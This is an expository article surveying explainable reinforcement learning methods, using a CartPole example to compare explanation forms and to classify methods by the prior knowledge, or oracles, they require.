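# Explainable reinforcement learning methods compared by the prior knowledge they need and the explanations they give

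## Reinforcement learning agents and the forms an explanation can take

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field that develops methods for helping people understand the behaviour of trained agents. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This method has produced agents that play Go, play Atari games, or control complex physical systems. These agents usually choose their actions using a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers set during training. Inspecting those numbers gives a person very little idea of what the agent will do next or why.

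Explanation methods for reinforcement learning agents differ in what they need before they can run and in the explanations they produce. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers, drew on a dozen earlier surveys, and found no consensus on how to classify these methods.

### A cart, a pole and two possible pushes

CartPole is a classic control problem now used as a small test for reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart and falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. In the version documented on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a library of test environments, the agent sees a state of four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical in radians, and the pole's angular velocity. The agent then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives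 a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A perfect CartPole episode earns one point per step for 500 steps, so its return is 500 with γ = 1 and about 99 with γ = 0.99.

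A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give each action a probability. A value function estimates expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the pole leans far to the right and is still falling, Q for a push to the left is small because the episode is about to end, while Q for a push to the right may be much larger. When the pole is nearly upright, the two values hardly differ because the agent can correct a wrong push on the next step.

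In practice the policy, the value function or both are neural networks. For CartPole, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each has 4,610 adjustable numbers. All of them can be inspected, but working out one action by hand would take more than four thousand multiplications, and the intermediate results have no names. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses the word simulatability for a person's ability to follow a policy from state to action. It takes from earlier work a distinction between the effort of working through one decision and the effort of reading the whole policy. A deep decision tree may need only a dozen checks per decision but still run to many pages, so a compact network can be easier to read as a whole.

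Imitation learning and language models also recur throughout the field. In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying the actions of another policy, the expert, instead of learning from reward. A language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word.

Readable policies for CartPole do exist. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, published one that fits on a line, learned from reward alone, and it reaches the maximum score of 500:

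```
if  -0.16 - 0.31*f0 - 2.1*f1 - 6.6*f2 - 2.3*f3 > 0:  Left,  else:  Right
```

Suppose the cart is at the centre of the track and rolling right, while the pole leans about three degrees to the right but is swinging back to the left. The program then computes the following.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −0.16 |
| f0, cart position | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| f1, cart velocity | 0.5 | −2.1 | −1.05 |
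| f2, pole angle | 0.05 | −6.6 | −0.33 |
| f3, pole angular velocity | −0.2 | −2.3 | +0.46 |
| Sum | | | −1.08 |

The sum is not above zero, so the action is Right.

### Local or global, by design or after training

A local explanation concerns one decision, here the push to the right in this state, while a global explanation concerns the whole policy. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives the examples of a game screen that highlights the pixels behind one move, which is local, and a decision tree that approximates everything the agent does, which is global. In CartPole, the table above is a local explanation and the one-line program is a global one.

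Anyone with a readable policy can run it on a single state to get a local explanation, which is why Saulières classifies readable policies as explanations of the policy and treats the explanation of each action as a by-product. Explaining a whole neural network policy from local explanations is harder, because even correct ones do not show what the network does in the states they leave out.

The other common distinction is whether an agent is designed to be readable or interpreted after training. *TREX* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Intrinsic methods restrict the agent from the start to a structure that people can follow, such as a tree or a program. The one-line CartPole policy is an example. Post-hoc methods start with a trained agent, typically an opaque network, and apply a separate procedure to interpret it. For instance, an engineer could train the 4,610-parameter network and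 then fit a small tree to its pushes. The tree is a surrogate, a readable stand-in for the network, and it may disagree with the network in some states. The one-line program chooses the pushes itself, so this mismatch cannot arise.

Among works that produce a readable policy, Saulières counted 54 that learn one directly and 34 that build a surrogate, with decision trees the most common form overall. The two categories can overlap in use. If the engineer discards the network and lets the tree control the cart, the tree becomes the policy. Its differences from the network may make it a worse controller, but they no longer make it a misleading explanation.

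### The same push in different forms

The published line is already an explanation in the form of a program, meaning an executable text with conditions and branches, built from commands that a reader understands. A reader can use it to work out what the agent will do in any state. The numbers are harder to interpret. The pole's angle has by far the largest weight but isn't always the dominant feature. The episode ends if the angle passes 0.21 radians, which caps its term at about 1.4, and in the example the cart's velocity counts for three times as much as the angle. The constant makes the program push right when the cart is centred and still and the pole is perfectly upright, even though left and right are equivalent in that situation. This preference is probably an accident of training, but the code doesn't indicate that.

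The clarity of a program also depends on its commands. Kohler and colleagues print two programs that each run a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. One gets every action from a single call to a stored policy, so a reader cannot see how the action is chosen. The other writes out three weighted sums, where the reader can see them, and picks the action with the largest.

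The CartPole line is an equation without the "if" and the "else". Equations suit tasks where the action is a quantity, such as how hard to push, because a formula over the state's features can produce it directly. They show how the action varies with each feature, but a long formula with products and powers can be as hard to picture as a small neural network.

A rule pairs a set of conditions with an action. One rule that covers the example is that the program pushes right if the cart is at or to the right of the centre, the cart's velocity is at least 0.5, the pole is not leaning left, and the pole's angular velocity is at least −0.5. This rule always holds for the program, since the sum cannot rise above −0.06 under those conditions. A rule is useful to someone who wants to know when the agent takes a given action, but it does not specify what the agent does in other states. If the pole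 in the example leaned slightly to the left, the rule would no longer apply, even though the program would still push right.

Covering a whole game takes many rules. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports that NUDGE, a rule-based agent, needed 16 rules with 46 conditions for the Atari submarine game Seaquest and averaged about 24 checks per decision. The paper's own agent, NEXUS, uses two to four rules and averages 2.5 to 3 checks per decision. It needs fewer because its rules choose among skills, each of which is a neural network that the rules do not describe.

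A decision tree arranges tests so that each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. The CartPole program can be written as a tree with one test, which checks whether 0.31·f0 + 2.1·f1 + 6.6·f2 + 2.3·f3 is below −0.16. In the example the left-hand side is 0.92, so the test fails and the tree chooses Right. A tree that tests weighted combinations like this is called an oblique tree, while an ordinary tree tests one feature per node, such as whether the cart's velocity exceeds 0.5. Single-feature tests are easier to read, but they can only approximate the program's slanted boundary in steps, and a close approximation takes many nodes. The path through a tree shows which tests determined the action, but not how close the values were to the thresholds. For example, left-hand sides of −1.24 and −0.161 lead to the same leaf.

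#### Feature contributions

A feature contribution is a number that measures how much one feature moved the decision. The last column of the table shows the simplest version. Velocity and angle favoured Right, angular velocity favoured Left, and position had no effect. Contributions can be read off as terms only when the policy is itself a sum. For other policies, researchers often use Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

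Calculating Shapley values requires an assumption about how the agent would act if some features were unknown, and this assumption can change the result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a car that turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance of its destination. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction contributes 0.5 and the distance contributes nothing. If the distance alone would also have been enough to make the car turn right, each contributes 0.25, even though the car turns right in both cases.

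The explanation also depends on which quantity the method divides among the features. In CartPole, with every unrevealed feature set to zero, dividing the program's sum gives back the terms in the table, with velocity three times as important as angle. Dividing the action instead, with Right scored as 1 and Left as 0, gives velocity and angle 1/6 each and angular velocity −1/3. Velocity and angle get equal shares because angular velocity alone would make the program choose Left, and adding either of the other two is enough to change the choice back to Right. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other.

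For agents that see images, the features are pixels, and their contributions form a heat map over the screen called a saliency map. One way to make this map is to blur a small patch of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes. All of these versions show which features mattered, but not what would have led to a different action.

#### Counterfactuals

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as a state that differs as little as possible from the original but in which the agent takes a chosen alternative action. For the program to push left with everything else unchanged, the cart's velocity would have to fall from 0.5 to below about −0.014, meaning the cart would have to be rolling very slightly to the left.

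An angular velocity below about −0.67 would also produce Left, as would a pole leaning more than 6.5 degrees to the left. The change in angle is numerically the smallest, but radians and track units per second are not comparable, so the meaning of "as little as possible" depends on the chosen scaling. Changing the position alone cannot produce Left, because the cart would have to be at −3.48 and the episode ends at −2.4.

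In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) ask that a counterfactual state be close to the original, change few features, be realistic, and respect cause and effect among the features. The last condition is hard to meet even in CartPole, because every push changes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity together. With images, realism is the harder condition to meet. Saulières reproduces an example in which a method generated a Ms. Pac-Man screen that made the agent go left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from it. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as gridworlds and Atari games.

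#### Scenes, graphs, concepts and prose

A selected scene is a short clip from a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions. Under CartPole's default physics, a clip that starts at the example state shows the agent push the cart right four times, which brings the pole upright and sets it swinging left, and then push the cart left. The viewer sees what the agent does but has to infer why.

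People will watch only a limited number of clips, so what they learn about an agent depends heavily on which clips are chosen. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) describe HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the decision has a large effect on how well the agent does, such as a car reaching its motorway exit. The CartPole state would probably not qualify, because one wrong push with the pole at three degrees does little harm. Milani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of selection favours extreme moments, which they consider useful where the stakes are high. It can also mislead because, as Amitai and Amir note, two agents may act alike at the critical moments and so produce similar summaries, even if one is far better overall.

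Graphs show the whole run instead of a few moments. Each node stands for a group of similar states, and arrows show which group tends to follow which. In CartPole, one node might hold all the states in which the cart rolls right under a pole that leans right, with an arrow to a node where the pole has tipped left. A reader can follow the stages of the behaviour but cannot see the differences between states within a node.

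Concepts are named ideas that link the raw numbers to the action. For example, "drifting right" could stand for any cart velocity above some threshold. The explanation would then be "the cart is drifting right and the pole is not yet leaning left, so push right", which is close to how a person would put it. How good the explanation is depends on who set the threshold and on whether the policy actually uses the concept or its actions only tend to match it.

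A sentence is the easiest form to read, for example "The agent pushes right because the cart is rolling right and the pole leans slightly to the right." This sentence leaves out the sizes of the two influences and the angular velocity, which counted against the push. Prose can also be fluent but wrong, as in "The agent pushes right because the cart has drifted left of the centre", when the cart is exactly at the centre and its position contributed nothing. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to summarise policies, and they warn of such hallucinations, plausible text that departs from what the agent really does. They add that prose may smooth over subtle patterns even when it contains no outright error.

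### Why one decision can be the wrong unit

In the CartPole example, the biggest reason for pushing the cart further right is that it is already rolling right. This looks backwards for an agent that must keep the cart from running off the end of the track.

To brake without dropping the pole, the cart first has to speed up. A push to the right moves the foot of the pole to the right and leaves the tip behind, so the pole leans left. The cart then has to push left to stay underneath it, and those leftward pushes slow the cart down. Neither the feature contributions, the tree, the counterfactual nor the program describes this sequence. The program's weights produce the manoeuvre, but a person can read every number in the program and still not see what the push to the right is for.

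*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) argues that feature scores may show what influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Methods taken from image classifiers have this limit because a classifier makes a single prediction, with no later steps to explain.

The reason for an action can also lie in the past. Gajcin and Dusparic use a gridworld in which the agent has to pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. If the agent moves right, a good explanation might be that it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is in that direction. In another version, the agent steps onto ice, where it runs a small risk of a heavy penalty. The useful explanation is that the agent's objectives put speed ahead of safety, which a list of the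 current square's features would not show.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, meaning its actions, from outcomes such as the return. In their example, a car reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally long. A sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels, so the sign's contribution score would be high for the turn and zero for the distance. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that Shapley values for a policy explain the agent's decisions but not its performance. Explaining performance requires asking how the return would change if the agent acted without a given feature.

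Some methods explain an action by showing the states, rewards or sequences of events it is likely to lead to. Saulières groups these under expected outcomes. For the push in CartPole, such an explanation would show the pole tipping left and the cart slowing down afterwards. Unlike methods that explain an action from the current state alone, these methods need a forecast, which can come from a value function, a model of the environment or recordings of the agent at work.

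## What counts as oracle knowledge

Oracle knowledge is anything a method needs besides the environment and its reward. The four kinds are a trained policy, a value function, a set of primitives (building blocks that a person supplies) and a language model. Most papers use the word "oracle" more narrowly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early work on policies written as programs, the oracle is a neural network policy that guides the search for a program. The definition here also covers a method's other prerequisites, which can be harder to obtain than a network.

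### What comes with the task

Nearly every method needs an environment and a reward, so neither counts as oracle knowledge. The environment includes the features the agent observes and the actions it can take. In CartPole, these are four numbers and two pushes. Hu and colleagues call the pushes "primitive actions", but they are part of the task, and nobody designs them to aid explanation.

Some methods need less than this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes how to learn logical rules from recorded state-action pairs. The rule learner itself neither runs the environment nor uses the reward.

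Other methods need more, such as a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every possible next state. Engineers rarely have one outside small simulations. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) rewrites a neural network policy as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. On a small task with two rooms, a key and a door, the method uses such a model to list all 16,944 reachable states and calculate the exact return of any policy. Garrido-Merchán calls this calculation a "policy-evaluation oracle", but it is a stronger requirement on the environment rather than oracle knowledge, because all of its information comes from the task.

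An environment and a reward are also enough to train a policy and a value function, given enough computing time, so an engineer can meet a method's requirement for a policy by training a network first. Primitives and language models bring in knowledge from outside the task, such as words for describing what the cart does, which that training does not provide.

### Policies as recordings, queries or weights

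A method requires a policy if it uses the behaviour or internal numbers of a policy other than the one it produces. The degree of this requirement depends on the kind of access the method needs.

The least demanding methods need only recorded traces. Somebody else may have recorded them, and the policy that produced them may no longer be available or may never have been a neural network. *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* (2022) learns outlines of game-playing programs using a data set recorded from a person.

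Traces cover only the states that the policy reached. A good CartPole agent rarely lets the pole lean ten degrees, so its recordings contain almost no examples of how to recover from there. A tree fitted to them has little data for choosing an action in that situation, and it will end up there more often than the network did because its own mistakes let the pole lean further.

With free queries, a method can put any state to the policy and read off the action. The standard way to use this access is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, sets out as a loop:

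1. Let the current student, such as a tree, control the agent for several episodes.
2. Query the oracle policy for its action in every state that the student reached.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data.
4. Fit a new student to all the data collected so far, and start again.

The procedure finally keeps the student with the highest reward. Kohler and colleagues contrast DAgger with behaviour cloning, which fits the student only to states that the expert visited. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of why the difference matters. A search for a steering program may produce one that drives the car into a wall under certain conditions. The network never does this, so its recordings lack the states in which the program needs guidance.

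The most demanding methods need the weights, the network's internal numbers. Orfanos uses them to translate a network into a tree without imitation. The network must consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. For a given set of active neurons, the network computes a weighted sum of the state's features. Orfanos builds an oblique tree that reproduces the network exactly. Each test in the tree checks whether one neuron is active, and each leaf holds the resulting sum.

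An exact translation of a network with n neurons into a tree has 2ⁿ paths. The CartPole network, with two layers of 64 neurons, would give more than 10³⁸, so an exact translation is readable only if the network is tiny. Orfanos's main comparison uses trees of depth six. AugTree, a second method in the thesis, needs both the network's weights and queries to it. It gives an ordinary tree learner the outputs of the network's hidden neurons as extra features and trains the tree to imitate the network.

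Each kind of access includes the weaker ones. Anyone who has the weights can query the policy, and anyone who can query it and run the environment can record traces. A customer who uses a controller through an online service may be able to query it but not see its weights.

### Value functions in advance or alongside

A method requires a value function in advance if it cannot start without existing estimates of V or Q. According to Saulières, Topin and Veloso's method, which turns a policy into a graph of grouped states, needs the policy, a value function and recordings. For other methods, the value function is optional. INTERPRETER, the tree-fitting method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), takes a policy and can also use its Q-function.

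How the agent learned determines how hard this requirement is to meet. A deep Q-network is a Q-function, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value, so anyone who has the agent also has the values. Actor-critic algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. An engineer who keeps only the actor would have to run it for many more episodes to fit a new value function.

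A value function is learned alongside the readable policy if it starts untrained and the two improve together. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) trains programs with estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average. A critic that supplies such estimates is not oracle knowledge, because it is learned entirely from the environment and the reward and isn't needed beforehand. It is still worth recording, because a critic kept after training can provide the forecasts that some explanations need.

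PROPEL is harder to classify because it trains a neural network policy and a program together, so no finished network exists at the start. Orfanos still lists it among the methods guided by an oracle, and Saulières counts its program as a surrogate. The network provides actions for the program to copy, whereas a critic only scores actions. PROPEL therefore requires a policy but trains its own, so an engineer cannot use it unchanged to explain an agent that has already finished training.

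### Primitives from single features to whole languages

A primitive is a building block that a person adds to what the environment reports. Named state features add the least, and often the environment already reports them. CartPole's environment supplies the cart's velocity and the pole's angle, so a tree that tests them uses no primitives. An Atari environment supplies pixels, so someone must provide a routine for finding the ball before a tree can test its position. Saulières gives the example of a method by Sieusahai and Guzdial that replaces the screen with a list of sprites (the small images of characters and objects) and their coordinates.

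Some cases fall in between. One of Qiu and Zhu's programs steers a four-legged robot through a maze. Its inputs include the positions of the robot and the goal, along with an angle and a distance calculated from the robot's position. The angle and distance add no new information, but somebody decided they would be useful, which makes them small primitives.

Predicates are statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as whether a door lies above the agent. Garrido-Merchán's method requires a fixed list of predicates, the objects and directions they can refer to, and a rule for deciding when each is true. This vocabulary can account for much of the method's success. In DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the method learned nine rules on an 8×8 grid that also earned average returns of 0.947 on a 6×6 grid and 0.988 on a 16×16 grid. Decision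 trees that tested absolute coordinates did as well on the original grid but scored zero on the others. CartPole has no objects or relations to describe, and there the method's rules earned lower returns than ordinary decision trees.

Labelled concepts require a person to name each concept and provide its correct values as training examples, from which a network learns to recognise it. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses a game of tag between two teams of robots. Its concepts include which opponent a robot should pursue, whether that opponent is within range, and which strategy the other team is following. The network must predict these before it chooses an action.

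A full domain-specific language (DSL) fixes the commands and also the ways of combining them. Qiu and Zhu's has two rules:

```
E ::= C | if B then C else E
B ::= θc + θ·X ≥ 0
```

A program E is either a controller C or a condition B that selects between a controller and a further program. The condition checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs X is at least zero, and training sets the weights θ. This grammar contains almost no knowledge about any particular task. That knowledge comes from C, for which Qiu and Zhu offer several options. C can be another weighted sum, which adds very little knowledge. It can be a PID controller, a standard formula in control engineering, if the engineer already knows that the formula suits the system. In the maze, C blends four skills, each a neural network that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand to walk in one direction.

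The steps from features to languages therefore measure how much of the explanation's form a person has fixed. They don't measure how much that person had to know about the task, so two methods that both require a DSL may need very different amounts of expertise.

### Language models as authors or commentators

A language model writes the policy if its output, usually a program or a set of rules, determines the agent's actions, and explains the policy if its output goes only to the reader. The two roles need different tests because a badly written policy usually earns a low return when it is run, while a false explanation doesn't affect the return. To find an error in an explanation, someone has to compare the text with the agent's behaviour.

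*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to match a user's question to an existing explanation tool and put the result into words. The system can also write a new rule-based policy to show the user what would have happened if the agent had followed it. The language model is still an explainer in this case, because the user wants to understand the original policy.

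Language models can also supply vocabulary. Admoni and colleagues mention work in which language models generate state abstractions, simplified descriptions of the agent's situation. The language model replaces the person who would otherwise write the primitives, and the abstractions it generates limit what the explanation can express.

### Other things that researchers call oracles

Zabounidis and colleagues use "oracle" for the human expert who supplies the concept labels. They write the expert's contribution as V(·), which looks like a value function but returns the correct concepts for an observation. Because the expert supplies vocabulary and not actions, the labels belong with the primitives. *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* also calls the person whose recorded games it uses an oracle, but that person supplies actions, so the recordings count as a policy requirement. The expert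 in the tag game can also correct a wrong concept while the robots are playing. This makes the expert part of the running system, which a list of things needed in advance doesn't capture well.

"Oracle" has an unrelated meaning in work on agents that answer questions. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) proposes a network that chooses actions and also answers queries about its environment, such as whether a warehouse robot can reach the loading dock from its current position. The oracle here is the network itself, not something the method needs. The paper also labels classical route-planning algorithms "Oracle" and uses them as an upper limit in its comparisons.

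The experiments used gridworlds with deterministic actions. Zakershahrak scored each answer about reachable squares by its overlap with the correct set of squares, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Overlap with the correct set | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Queries only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The network trained only on queries identified almost exactly where the agent could go but was poor at getting it there. Correct answers about an environment are therefore weak evidence about how an agent chooses its actions.

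### Earlier ways of sorting the field

Existing surveys mostly sort methods by what they explain or by when the explanation arises. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* shows how much a method's classification depends on which criterion is used. Its method first trains a neural network policy and then searches a domain-specific language for a program that imitates it.

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify explanations as local or global and as intrinsic or post-hoc, distinctions they borrow from research on other kinds of machine learning. They call the program search intrinsic and global, though they note that its programs mimic a network. Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent they explain. Feature importance covers the immediate reasons for single actions, "learning process and MDP" covers the effects of training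 experience and of parts of the task such as the reward, and the policy level covers long-term behaviour. They put the program search under feature importance, among methods that convert an existing policy into a readable format. Under either classification, the program search needs a policy it can query and a DSL.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Puiutta and Veith's categories ignore components specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward, and that those of Milani and colleagues overlap, because a program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. Their own categories are the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. They also review methods that build in human knowledge, which they think earlier surveys neglected, and so come close to asking who supplies the primitives. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable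 reinforcement learning (XRL)*, sorts 189 studies into interpretable agents, intrinsic explainability and post-hoc explainability, and matches these categories to questions users might ask, such as how to get the agent to do something.

Saulières's survey classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. In the policy category, the survey lists 88 works that produce a readable policy, in the following forms.

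| Form | Learned directly | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical policy | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Total given | 54 | 34 |

The surrogate rows add up to 35, so one of the survey's figures is off by one. A hierarchical policy splits a task into subtasks and uses one policy to choose among lower-level policies.

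Puiutta and Veith concluded in 2020 that most methods imitate and simplify a complex model, while Saulières counts more policies learned directly than surrogates. The results differ partly because Saulières includes eight hierarchical works and four directly learned trees that were not aimed at interpretability. Without them, 42 directly learned policies remain, still more than the surrogates. The surveys also differ in scope, since Puiutta and Veith classified only 15 methods and included explanations that produce no readable policy.

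Most of the trees in the table are surrogates, while most of the rules are learned directly, probably because of how each form can be trained. Ordinary decision trees use hard yes-or-no tests, which rule out the small, gradual adjustments that neural networks learn by. Fitting a tree to a finished policy's actions avoids this problem. Most of the directly learned logical rules use a technique that makes logic trainable like a network.

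All 34 surrogates require a policy by definition. The 54 others do not, but they may require other prior knowledge. For example, Saulières describes directly learned rules that rely on background knowledge and a directly learned program that relies on a domain-specific language (DSL).

### What the requirements reveal and where they blur

Orfanos divides methods for programmatic reinforcement learning, where policies are programs, into oracle-guided methods, which imitate a neural network policy, and oracle-free methods, which learn from reward. Imitation is easier because the network provides the right action in each state, while reward arrives late and does not show which action earned it. However, a small program may be unable to represent what the network does. *SPOT* (2025) makes the same point about decision trees, which it trains directly, and cites evidence that optimising a small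 tree for reward can beat imitating a complex policy.

The division between guided and free methods leaves out the other requirements. Qiu and Zhu's title describes reinforcement learning "without oracles", and their programs do learn without a policy to imitate, but the maze program calls four pretrained networks. These networks are policies, but they count as primitives because the program uses them as commands rather than copying them. In a harder maze, Qiu and Zhu also assume that an expert supplies a simplified map. Someone with only an environment and a reward could not run either experiment.

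Some methods fall on both sides of the division. Garrido-Merchán's method first imitates a network and then edits the resulting rules, keeping an edit only if it raises the return. When the network was undertrained, the edited rules outperformed it in all 15 runs. By then the rules no longer described the network faithfully, because the edits had changed its decisions wherever doing so raised the return.

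The requirements determine whether a method can explain an existing agent. An engineer who has only log files from a deployed controller can fit rules to the traces but cannot run DAgger, which requires querying the controller and running the environment. Methods that learn a readable policy from reward would only produce a new controller, which may behave quite differently from the deployed one.

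The environment's designer supplies the vocabulary in CartPole, the researcher does in Garrido-Merchán's gridworlds, and a domain expert does in the robot game. An explanation can include only what its vocabulary can express. If nobody defines a predicate for the distance to the door, no rule can refer to that distance, even if the network relies on it.

Many methods have several requirements, and different outputs may depend on different ones. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a system that learns programs for scheduling jobs. The system summarises the raw state as human-understandable concepts, the program uses these to choose actions, and a language model then explains the program in prose. Only the prose explanation requires the language model, since the program would still run and a person could still read it without one. The program itself requires the concepts, because its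 conditions would otherwise have nothing readable to test.

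## Copying an existing policy into a tree, rules or a program

If an engineer can query a trained network, fitting a readable policy to it is an ordinary prediction problem. Each training example pairs a state with the network's action in that state, and a tree or program learns to predict the action. Recordings of the network's own behavior leave out many of the states the copy needs to learn from.

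### How a copy drifts off course

As the previous section explained, a copy's mistakes carry it into states that the recording barely covers. This can happen even with a small error rate. Suppose a CartPole tree agrees with its network in 99% of the recorded states. Over 500 steps it makes about five mistakes on average and, if the mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of episodes contain none. The 99% no longer applies in the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake, so another mistake becomes more likely. Image classifiers don't have this problem because a wrong label doesn't affect the next picture.

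Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, found that such recordings are also unbalanced. A good balancing policy keeps the system close to upright nearly all the time, so thousands of almost identical states outnumber the few that decide whether an episode succeeds. Missing states also caused failures in their pendulum task, where the network swung the pendulum up quickly and held it there. Trees fitted to its episodes chose wrong actions in the regions it had skipped.

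DAgger, described in the previous section, fixes this by querying the network for actions in the states the tree reaches. If the first tree lets the pole lean eight degrees, the training data for the second tree include the network's actions for recovering from that lean.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared a close relative of DAgger with two methods that choose the states in advance. One uses only states from the network's own episodes, and the other draws random states from a box around the region the network visited. All three methods fitted oblique trees to 30,000 examples. The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, meaning that its average return over 100 episodes reached a set threshold.

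| Task | Network's own episodes | Random states | States the tree reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | over 10 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | over 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

On Lunar Lander, no tree of up to ten levels succeeded when trained only on the network's own episodes, but two levels were enough once the training data covered other states. Training on random states worked equally well there but failed on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards. Random states may be physically impossible, for example when their sine and cosine values don't match any angle. They may also lie where the network chooses bad actions. In MountainCar, the network wrongly pushed right in a corner of the state space that its episodes never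 reached, and trees trained on random states copied this error.

The states that the tree reaches can actually occur, and many are close to ones the network visits. But collecting them takes longer. On CartPole, the iterative method took about 34 minutes to cover all ten tree depths, while using the network's own episodes took three.

### A program search guided by a network

Neurally Directed Program Search, the method in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to programs in 2018. It starts from a sketch, which is a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves parts for the search to fill in. For car racing, the sketch allows PID controllers joined by "if" and "else". A PID controller calculates its output from the current difference between a target and a sensor reading, the sum of recent differences, and the latest change in the reading.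 The search finds the weights in each controller and the conditions for switching between them.

It then proceeds as follows:

1. Drive one lap with the network and record the sensor readings and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and act much like the network. Run each one and start from the program with the highest return.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, query the network at every step of that lap and add the answers to the data.
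4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their numbers to bring their actions as close as possible to the network's.
5. Run the closest program. If its return is higher than the previous program's, go back to step 3. Otherwise, keep the previous program.

The fourth step minimises a distance, summed over all recorded histories h:

d = Σ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

The search uses this distance, which compares one action at a time, because the return is a poor guide to small changes. A slightly different weight can send the car off the track and lose most of a lap's reward.

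The experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The inputs were 29 sensors, and the outputs were steering and acceleration. Removing one part of the method at a time shows how much each contributes. A dash means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race.

| Version | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
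| Full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without "if" and "else" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Without the network | 2:07.09 | – |
| Without added inputs | – | – |
| Without the sketch | – | – |

Without added inputs, the method is plain imitation, and its programs could not finish a lap on either track. The sketch matters as much as the added inputs, so the method's success depends on somebody knowing that PID controllers suit racing cars.

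The program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. With its notation simplified, it reads:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

gap = target - engine_speed
acceleration = 3.97 * gap
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five gaps)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

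A reader can see that the car speeds up when the engine runs below its target and eases off when the engine speed is rising. Track positions run from −1 to 1, so the car is probably outside the 0.001 band most of the time and the first target rarely applies. Removing all branches added only 0.04 seconds to the lap time on the easier track, which is consistent with this.

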